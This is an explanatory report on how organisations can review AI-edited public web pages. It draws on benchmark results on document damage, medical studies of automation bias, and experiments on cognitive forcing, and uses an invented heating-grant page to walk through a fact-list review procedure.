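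GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 on average after two interactions and 71.5 after 20. The older GPT-4.1 fell from 88.9 to 49.5. The three strongest models in the test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, had damaged about a quarter of the content on average by the end. Longer documents were damaged more. In a comparison of document lengths, GPT-5.4 ended at 89.9 with documents of about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and at 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. The invented grant page would be somewhat shorter than 2,000 tokens, so it falls at the safer end.

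Around 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the document's score by at least ten points, while other rounds left it almost intact. Such a failure had occurred in 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs after two interactions and in 55.2% after 20. It is therefore easy to trust a tool too soon. If one edited document in seven contains a serious failure, someone who tries the tool on three documents has a better than 60% chance of seeing none.

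Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. A reviewer might therefore find all 25 claims on the invented page and still have to check whether each is right.

The researchers also tested whether cheaper, general-purpose measures could replace their specialised scoring. Similarity scores based on embeddings were too high, because a document with serious errors can still look very similar to the original overall. Even the best general measure, a judgement by GPT-5.4, explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores on hard cases. An organisation should be wary of any tool that offers a single "similarity score" as proof that an edit was safe.

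The DELEGATE-52 benchmark drew enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a deliberate stress test with little human checking between steps, and says the test does not measure a model's overall ability or user satisfaction. Commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, which the test setup lacked. Microsoft puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, but at less than 1% on average for Python code.

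The benchmark's round trip works only with edits that have an exact opposite. "Put this in plain language" has none, so the benchmark excludes the task that the invented agency gives its AI tool. A page also goes through far fewer than 20 edits before publication, so the long-run figures apply better to a page that AI updates every month for two years without anyone comparing it with the original.

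Newer models have since replaced the ones that Microsoft's researchers tested, and they probably do better. Final scores on the researchers' benchmark rose quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) reports results from OfficeEditBench, a September 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI systems preserve the rest of an office file when they edit it. Three systems attempted 50 easy tasks. Codex scored 90 out of 100 on each of the first four but failed the strict check on all of them. Doubao passed those four but scored only 10 on several tasks that Codex completed perfectly. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so these scores can't show how much models have improved since April, but they do show that some newer systems still made mistakes on simple edits.

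### Rewriting the whole text or proposing edits

An organisation can limit these risks partly by choosing how the AI edits. The AI can rewrite the whole text, or it can propose separate edits for a person to accept or reject one by one, as with tracked changes in a word processor.

When a model regenerates a page, it may reword even sentences that needed no work, so the reviewer has to treat the whole page as new. A diff, which shows what differs between two versions, helps less than usual because it marks nearly everything as changed.

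When edits are only proposed, the original wording stays unless someone agrees to replace it. In the invented case, the reviewer would see a line through "unless you are a tenant and your landlord agrees in writing" and would have to approve the deletion. This display would also help the agency judge whether the tool had stayed within standard editing. Ordinary software has to produce the display by comparing the two versions, because a model's own summary of its changes could leave something out.

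There are still good reasons to regenerate a whole text instead of suggesting individual edits. A page that follows the order of the regulations may need a new structure before an applicant can use it, and small corrections won't provide one. Reviewing edits one by one also gets tedious, and after 60 sensible suggestions, a reviewer may well accept the next 20 without reading them.

Edits that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a page mentions the landlord's written consent twice, once under eligibility and once in the list of documents. One suggestion removes the first mention because the list covers it, and another removes the second because the eligibility section covers it. Each is reasonable alone, but a reviewer who accepts both has deleted the requirement, so someone still has to read the finished page from beginning to end.

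Neither Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment nor DELEGATE-52 had a person accept edits one at a time, so their evidence on this method is indirect, but it suggests that narrower tasks do less damage. Grammar edits changed the essays far less than rewrites did, and models in DELEGATE-52 handled local changes better than tasks that reorganised a whole document. Giving a model editing tools is not enough by itself. When Microsoft's researchers let four models run code and work on files directly, all four did worse, and GPT-5.4's final score dropped from 71.5 to 68.3.

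English Wikipedia's policy favors AI-proposed edits over AI rewrites. On 20 March 2026, its volunteer editors accepted a rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. The previous guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch.

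The rule has an exception that lets editors ask a model to suggest "basic copyedits" to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes this wording, along with a warning that models can change a text's meaning until the cited sources no longer support it. An earlier version, which Adair quotes, allowed a model to suggest "refinements", a looser word that could cover substantial rewriting. The copyediting exception was still in force in October, according to *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026) on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog.

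The words "their own writing" matter to the exception because the person who accepts or rejects each suggestion also wrote the sentence and, ideally, read the source behind it. That person is best placed to notice when a small correction has changed a claim. In the invented agency, this would be the official who drafted the grant page.

Wikipedia allows AI to produce a whole text only for translation, and a person must then verify the result. Its rules on AI are also hard to enforce. IBTimes UK reports Lebleu's figures from a detection company, which flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Lebleu said the fall might be due to the new rules or to AI text becoming harder to detect.

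A government office can't copy this rule unchanged, since it may want AI to rewrite difficult pages, but it could divide the work by stage. The invented agency might let the tool regenerate the page once, before the colleague who knows the scheme reviews it, and allow only proposed edits after that. The colleague would compare the whole page with the official's draft once, and each later AI edit would appear as a visible change to wording that someone had already checked.

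## How often reviewers catch errors in AI-drafted text

Comparing the new page with the official's draft protects readers only if the colleague notices the errors. Experiments in medicine, where a missed error can be fatal, suggest that qualified people often don't. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of errors in a text that a reviewer finds.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

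More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A patient writes in, a model drafts a reply, and a doctor edits the draft if necessary and sends it.

Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

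The medical reference service epocrates reports that, for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others edited each draft and still left the error in. A manager looking at a log of edits might have concluded that those who made edits had reviewed the reply properly.

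In the survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Calling the drafts helpful is fair, since 14 of the 18 contained no such error. The safety rating is harder to defend, because all but one of the doctors had sent at least one reply with an error in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

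The experiment was a small simulation with invented patients. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

Clinicians also seem more selective in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they used few of the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes 16 weeks of live use among Dutch-speaking clinicians, who started from a blank reply for 42% of their 919 messages. Only 227 messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the AI's text. Clinicians can't pass on errors from a draft they discard, but rejecting unhelpful drafts is a different skill from spotting a plausible but dangerous one. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often they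 catch errors in the drafts they keep.

### Automation bias in mammography

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that researchers first described automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, in aviation and later found it in medicine. The clearest measurement of it comes from breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

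| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the beginners, though they still got most of those images wrong. An organisation that judged its reviewers only on texts the AI had handled well would therefore struggle to tell strong reviewers from weak ones.

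The sizes of these drops don't carry over to everyday practice. The researchers chose the fake AI system's suggestions, and Sánchez points out that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with unaided reading, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

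A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged 63.3% of cases unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw its false finding. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. Expertise may therefore protect reviewers better than it appeared to in the mammogram experiment, although each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

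An AI tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and the test set contained unusually many errors. Still, a publisher should hesitate before giving reviewers a tool that highlights doubtful sentences, because they may read the other sentences less carefully.

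People sometimes do better with AI. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a person can check quickly, such as a spot on an image. A whole diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning to check as to produce. In a trial of 50 doctors working on complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, so Sánchez treats the explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, reviewers will do better with a list of specific changes to check than with a finished page to approve.

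### Why attention slips

Fluent prose may make reviewers miss errors, because a confident, well-made sentence looks like the work of someone who knew the facts. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly and calls it only a plausible concern.

Other evidence also supports the idea that rare errors dull attention. Biro and colleagues thought the doctors "may have" grown less vigilant during the experiment because most of the drafts were sound. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists' average reading time fell over the session, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), though practice could also explain that. More than a fifth of the drafts in the doctors' experiment were faulty. A good AI tool makes fewer mistakes, which is better for readers but gives the reviewer even less reason to stay alert.

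Time pressure makes missed errors more likely. Biro and colleagues suggested that overextended doctors may eagerly adopt any technology that promises relief, despite the risks. But errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies can leave doctors with extra editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If correcting a draft properly takes as long as writing the reply, much of the time an AI tool appears to save may come from skipping the correction.

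The order of reading also affects what a reviewer checks. A doctor who reads the patient's message first can form an opinion and compare the draft with it. Starting with the draft makes the doctor more likely to ask whether it sounds reasonable, and advice about a stomach virus sounds reasonable for a child who is vomiting. One possible cause of the missed errors, according to Medical Economics, is that people stop looking for alternatives once the AI's answer seems plausible. In the invented heating-grant case, "for homeowners" would also sound reasonable, because homeowners can apply.

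*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer who has to search for the grant regulations is therefore more likely to trust the AI's version than one who already has them open.

Even a reviewer who knows the right answer may not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee doctors classified some cases correctly even though the AI estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed their recommendation for the patient's care to follow the AI. In publishing, a colleague might similarly notice the odd wording about homeowners, assume somebody had a reason for it, and approve the page.

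Training does not reliably prevent these effects. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped at all.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An official could be just as credulous about a page from a respected colleague, so the text would still need a careful second reader if a person wrote it instead of an AI.

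### Where human correction works

Reviews of medical AI also contain a much more encouraging figure. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, state that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which gives more detail. The percentages are shares of notes that contained at least one such error, and different people made the corrections in each of two stages.

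Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

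| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total | All errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 7.4 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 0.4 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 0.3 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remaining errors by about half. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who were left with the errors the transcriptionists had missed. But almost all the improvement came from people whose whole job was correction and who could listen to the recording.

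When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that some clinicians may not review their notes thoroughly, "if they do so at all".

A publisher should probably expect less than a 91% reduction from reviewers of AI-edited text. Speech-recognition errors are often nonsense that an attentive reader would notice, as when the software transcribed "follow up in 3 to 5 days" as "neck veins are evaluated". Other errors in the notes were closer to what a language model might produce, such as "adequate evaluation" where the doctor had said "inadequate evaluation", but the study does not give separate catch rates for errors that read smoothly.

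Careful readers also differ in which errors they find. Two members of the research team marked errors independently, and in the notes both annotated, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one reader found were minor, but about a fifth involved clinical information. This supports using a second reviewer for texts where one missed error would have serious consequences.

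### Finding what is missing

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that reviewing AI-drafted text can't catch omissions. Williams, who works in the New York courts, studied the rules that require lawyers to check AI-drafted documents. A lawyer can look up an invented citation because it is on the page, but nothing on the page shows that the AI has left out a binding precedent or a material fact. Williams says the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output can't satisfy the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

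If this is right, publishers have a serious problem, because omissions are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, however, reviewers judged that 16.7% of omissions could cause major harm, compared with 44% of the sentences the AI had invented.

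The experiment with the 20 doctors seems at first to contradict Williams. As Fox and colleagues note, the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Five of the 20 flagged the reply that missed the child's ketoacidosis. AI checkers, by contrast, do far worse on omissions than on other errors.

But the doctors had the patient's message beside the output, and they knew which symptoms should worry a doctor. Their results therefore support a narrower version of the argument: people with the source and some expertise can find an omission, though most of these doctors did not, while people who have only the output can find one only by luck or from their own knowledge. Four faulty drafts are also too few to show that people catch both kinds of error equally well.

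Zhou and colleagues' notes offer better evidence of what reviewers can catch when they have the source. The software's text contained 2,829 errors involving missing words, and 174 remained after the transcriptionists had finished, a fall of 94%. Errors involving added words fell by 95.5%, so transcriptionists with access to the recording dealt with missing words almost as well as with extra ones. Their task was easier in one way than checking an AI rewrite, because a missing word often leaves a visibly broken sentence, while a rewrite that drops an exception still reads as complete.

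Williams's conclusion that the reviewer must redo the work fits text that AI has drafted from scratch, such as a legal brief, because no earlier document lists everything that belongs in it. When AI edits an existing text, the reviewer can use the original to see what the new version should contain, and comparing the two takes much less effort than writing either. In the invented heating-grant case, the colleague can check the new page against the official's draft without working out again who qualifies, though this won't reveal anything the official forgot to include.

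### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the text

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people check a text more closely when they know a machine produced it. In the experiment, 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, edited abstracts of research papers. Some people got the published abstracts, written by human researchers, and others got versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the four conditions disclosed the source. Each person edited three abstracts with extracts from the papers alongside, and could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

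When Hazra and colleagues didn't disclose the source, people made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts, which they found more readable, than to human-written ones. People with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI text more heavily. When the source was disclosed, people edited both kinds of abstract by similar amounts, mainly because they made fewer changes to text they knew a human had written. Learning that AI had written an abstract made little difference to how much they changed it.

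The experiment gives some indirect support to the suspicion about fluent prose, since people left readable text alone without knowing where it came from. However, Hazra and colleagues counted edits rather than errors caught, and the two can differ widely, as with the doctors who reworded faulty replies without fixing them. Light editing was also often the right choice, since reviewers accepted the AI's abstracts about as readily as the human ones. In interviews, people said that disclosure made them feel more accountable. That makes it worth telling the invented agency's colleague that AI rewrote the page, but the note probably won't help them catch many more errors unless the official's draft comes with it.

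### From clinics to newsrooms and offices

Journalists can miss AI errors too, although the evidence is much more limited. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes two professional journalists who used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. An editor later found six major errors and eight minor ones. AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. Many were scriptwriting problems, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. When the editor questioned a character's line about "training my own railings", the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

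These counts include only errors that survived, so they don't give a catch rate, and two people are too few to represent a profession. The answer about the railings is still useful because the journalist had noticed the phrase but gave the AI the benefit of the doubt.

The medical results only partly carry over to publishing. Rating a mammogram requires judging an ambiguous image, whereas a reviewer can look up the maximum heating grant in a public regulation. A publisher can also give a page half an hour and a second reader, which few doctors can do for a routine message. These differences should make a publisher's reviewers more successful at catching errors. But a web page is usually much longer than a reply to a patient and contains more claims to check, and an error on it can mislead thousands of people.

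A publisher should treat the doctors' two-thirds miss rate as a warning and measure how many errors its own reviewers miss before assuming they do better. It also shouldn't rely on a written instruction to check. Williams cites an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed documents containing invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking the task needed.

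Working conditions probably matter more than the reviewer's profession. If the colleague at the invented agency gets only the finished page and checks it between other tasks, their position is much like that of the 20 doctors, or worse, since the doctors had the patient's message. A colleague who has the official's draft, the regulations and time set aside for correction is closer to the transcriptionists, who had the recordings.

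## Carrying out the review

A reviewer who has the official's draft, the regulations and enough time can still skim the new page and approve it. A six-step procedure makes skimming harder, mainly because the reviewer has to work out what the page must contain before reading the AI's version.

1. Freeze one version of the text.
2. Give the reviewer the sources, the last text that a person approved, and a diff between that text and the new one.
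3. List the facts the page must contain, before reading the AI version.
4. Mark each fact as present, absent or altered, then look for claims that aren't on the list.
5. Read the whole page for what it implies and for its tone.
6. Approve, correct or reject it, with reasons.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on tasks other than publishing, so the case for the whole procedure rests partly on analogy.

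### Preparing the material

Freezing a version means that neither people nor software may change the text during the review. Otherwise the reviewer's comments may refer to words that no longer exist. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) presents InkSync, an experimental text editor in which writers can keep typing while a language model prepares suggestions. Some suggestions then apply to wording the writer has already removed, so the software has to discard them. In the invented heating-grant case, the web team would save the AI's rewrite under a version number, and the colleague's verdict would cover only that version.

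The reviewer should compare the new text with the last version that a person approved in full. For the invented grant page, this is the official's draft. When AI updates the page a year later, it will be the version the head of unit signed off, even if the tool has produced five versions since. If reviewers compare each AI version only with the previous AI version, every change looks small, and "must" can become "should" and then "it is best to" without anyone noticing that a requirement has become advice.

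A diff compares every character, so it catches small changes that a person might miss, such as a "must" that became "should" in the middle of a long paragraph. A diff and a careful look at the surrounding paragraphs may be enough after a light edit, but after a full rewrite the diff marks nearly everything and is easy to misread.

Suppose the official's draft says, under "When to apply": "If your heating has failed, you may start work before you apply, as long as you apply within 14 days." The AI tool moves the exception to a new section near the end and rewrites it: "If your heating breaks down, you can replace it straight away and apply afterwards." The diff shows a deletion in one place and an addition several paragraphs later, with dozens of other marks between them. A reviewer who finds the exception in its new position will probably conclude that the tool has moved it, and may not notice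 that the 14-day limit is gone. An applicant who replaced a broken boiler in January and applied in March would get nothing.

More elaborate displays have a similar weakness. InkSync warns the writer when a model labels a suggested edit as adding information, and the model's labels matched a hand check of 200 edits 97.5% of the time. A separate audit view highlights the AI-written passages that remain in the document. These features would help catch an invented claim such as "Studies show that heat pumps lower bills". But deleting a time limit adds no information, and the audit view can't highlight deleted words. To notice the deletion, the reviewer needs a record of what the page should say, made independently of the new version.

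### Listing the facts first

The fact list is that record. In the invented case, the colleague reads the regulations and the official's draft and lists each fact the page must contain, with the paragraph of the regulations that supports it. Each entry should be a single statement. If the colleague wrote "exception for broken heating" as one entry, the AI version would seem to contain it. Using two entries, one for starting work early and one for applying within 14 days, shows that the AI version omits the 14-day limit.

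Working from the regulations as well as the draft can also reveal the official's own mistakes. The draft has 25 checkable claims, but the colleague's list has 26 entries because the invented regulations exclude second homes, an exclusion the official forgot to mention. A diff could not show this omission because the fact is missing from both versions.

There is a reasonable case for reading the AI version first. The reviewer sees the page as an applicant would, notices at once if it's confusing, and knows which parts of a long regulation to look up. But the AI's wording then shapes what the reviewer looks for.

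Psychologists and designers have tested ways to prevent this, called cognitive forcing, which make people think for themselves when they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to request it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

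When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, against 48% for people using the forcing designs. The first group found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, against 27% with forcing. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a pause.

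People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did better against wrong advice with the designs they trusted and liked less. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. A publisher should care most about how reviewers do when the AI is wrong, because wrongly questioning a correct sentence takes a few minutes, while missing a false one can lose an applicant the grant.

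Experts behave somewhat differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They also rated the AI as less useful, but took no longer than the others. Deciding first therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them less open to all advice. A fact list helps here because each entry points to a source, so if the colleague disagrees with the AI about a deadline, they can look it up again instead of defending a first impression.

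Some prompts that ask reviewers to think harder may achieve nothing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a task closer to publishing. In it, 214 people reviewed AI-written documents, including a news summary and a set of meeting minutes, along with the AI's plan for writing each one. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the document. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

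People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked to consider what might change, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Users thought the question about what might change was more helpful. An adjusted analysis in the same paper reverses the ranking of the groups by accuracy, so the advantage of the assumptions question is doubtful. A fact list might work better, because a question such as "What does regulation 4 say about tenants?" has a right answer and these prompts did not, but none of these experiments tested a fact list on a web page.

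### Checking each fact

Once the list is complete, the colleague opens the AI version and gives every entry one of three verdicts. "Present" means that the new page states the fact with the same force and scope, and puts it where the people it affects will find it. Some entries from the invented case follow.

| Fact on the list (invented) | AI version (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants must own the home | "The grant is for homeowners." | Present |
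| Tenants may apply if the landlord agrees in writing | Nothing under eligibility | Absent |
| Applicants must apply before work starts | "You should apply before work starts." | Altered |
| If the heating has failed, work may start first | "You can replace it straight away and apply afterwards." | Present |
| In that case, they must apply within 14 days | Nothing | Absent |
| The grant pays up to €6,000 to replace an oil boiler | "The grant pays €6,000 to replace an old boiler." | Altered |
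| Second homes do not qualify | Nothing | Absent |

The colleague also marks the promise to decide "within eight weeks" as altered, since the agency only aims to meet that deadline. In total, 20 facts are present, three are absent and three are altered.

Next the colleague checks the AI version against the list of required facts, sentence by sentence, and crosses out every claim that matches an entry. Any remaining claim needs a source or must be cut. This is how the colleague finds the uncited studies, because the list has no entry on heating bills.

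The list also helps the colleague decide what to leave out of a short text, such as the page's summary. A two-sentence summary can't hold all 26 facts, but the colleague can mark the few it must not contradict or hide. The tenants' exception is one of these, so the colleague can change "for homeowners" to "for homeowners and some tenants".

### Reading the whole page

A page can state every fact correctly and still mislead. Suppose the invented AI version opens with "Getting your grant is easy: just follow these four steps". All 26 facts are correct, but the sentence implies that anyone who follows the steps will be paid. If the page lists the documents before the conditions, a reader might pay for an energy certificate before learning that the grant doesn't cover gas boilers.

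The colleague should read the page from beginning to end, ideally as particular applicants would. A tenant may stop at the first line that seems to exclude them. Someone whose heating failed yesterday will look for permission to call an installer and ignore most of the rest. For each applicant, the colleague asks what that person would do next and whether the regulations support it. The colleague should also check the tone during this reading, because a warning about losing the grant doesn't work if it sounds like friendly advice.

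Some editors would do this reading first, because after checking 26 entries the colleague will find it hard to read the page like someone who has never heard of the scheme. If only one person is available, they should still check the fact list first, since readers will usually complain about an unclear page, but a missing exception on a clear page may go unnoticed for months. If two people are available, the other one can read the page without preparation.

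### Approving, correcting or rejecting

The reviewer can approve the frozen version, correct it, or reject it and send it back. Correction is suitable when the faults are few and the fixes are obvious. In the invented case, the colleague restores five passages from the official's draft, deletes the reference to studies and rewrites the opening. The colleague sends the sentence about second homes to the official because it has no approved wording yet.

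A person should make these corrections by hand, because an AI tool asked to "restore the tenants' exception" may also rephrase sentences that have already passed the check. The corrected page is a new version, but a diff against the reviewed one will show only a few changes, and someone can check each of them. Rejecting the page makes more sense when it has so many faults that correcting them would amount to writing a new one.

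Requiring reviewers to give reasons seems to improve their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and backed it with fictitious references. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

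| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% |

The students who wrote reasons became more selective without rejecting more good advice, unlike the radiologists who made a diagnosis first. But writing the reasons took time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from 121 to 297 seconds, about 22 seconds more per suggestion.

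Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they offered "stronger evidence" or were "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". A reviewer could fill in a form just as mechanically. The form should therefore require details that the reviewer can find only by checking, such as the paragraph of the regulations that supports each "present" and the correct wording for each "altered", rather than comments like "Reads well".

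### An expert, an editor or both

The procedure needs someone who knows the subject, because the quality of the list depends on how well its writer understands it. But experts know the rules so well that they can supply a missing condition from memory and think they have read it. An editor who doesn't know the scheme is more likely to ask what "eligible property" means. If the agency has only one reviewer, it should choose the expert. If it has two, it should have the expert check the facts and the editor read the page without being briefed first.

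A full second check of every fact takes a lot of work. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose an arrangement that takes less work, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person settles it. Using more than 41,000 existing human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, they calculated that this arrangement would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. It would have needed the second person in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

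The invented agency could adapt this by having the colleague and an AI checker mark the 26 facts separately, then sending only their disagreements to a second expert. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to the most experienced people, who would then spend their time on the hard cases.

But when the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than the ordinary arrangement, which is a serious drawback for review. People and AI often made the same mistakes, so either nobody called the second person or the second person sided with the AI. The gains came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. If an AI checker is poor at noticing omissions, it and a tired colleague may both mark a missing exception as present, and the second person will never see the entry. The second person should check exceptions, deadlines and anything else that could cost a reader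 money or endanger them, whether or not the first two agree.

### What automated checkers add

AI checkers are cheap and can find errors that people overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high level of reasoning, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

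Different models found different errors, but three runs of the same model found nothing extra. An organisation that wants more coverage should therefore add another model instead of repeating the first. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. One paper, for example, had lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

The checker would be harder to use than its score of 71 suggests. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. Some probably identified real faults in the original papers, but an editor would have to read all of them to find out. Another AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked its decisions. The systems were given only the altered papers, whereas a publisher can also give a checker the sources and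 the earlier draft.

Access to the source isn't enough, as Fox and colleagues found with AI-written clinical notes. They removed a known fact from each of 293 notes and asked AI models to compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models did little better than chance when asked for an overall judgement. Two methods that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better.

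| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall score, with no fact list | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list and check in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list and check in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

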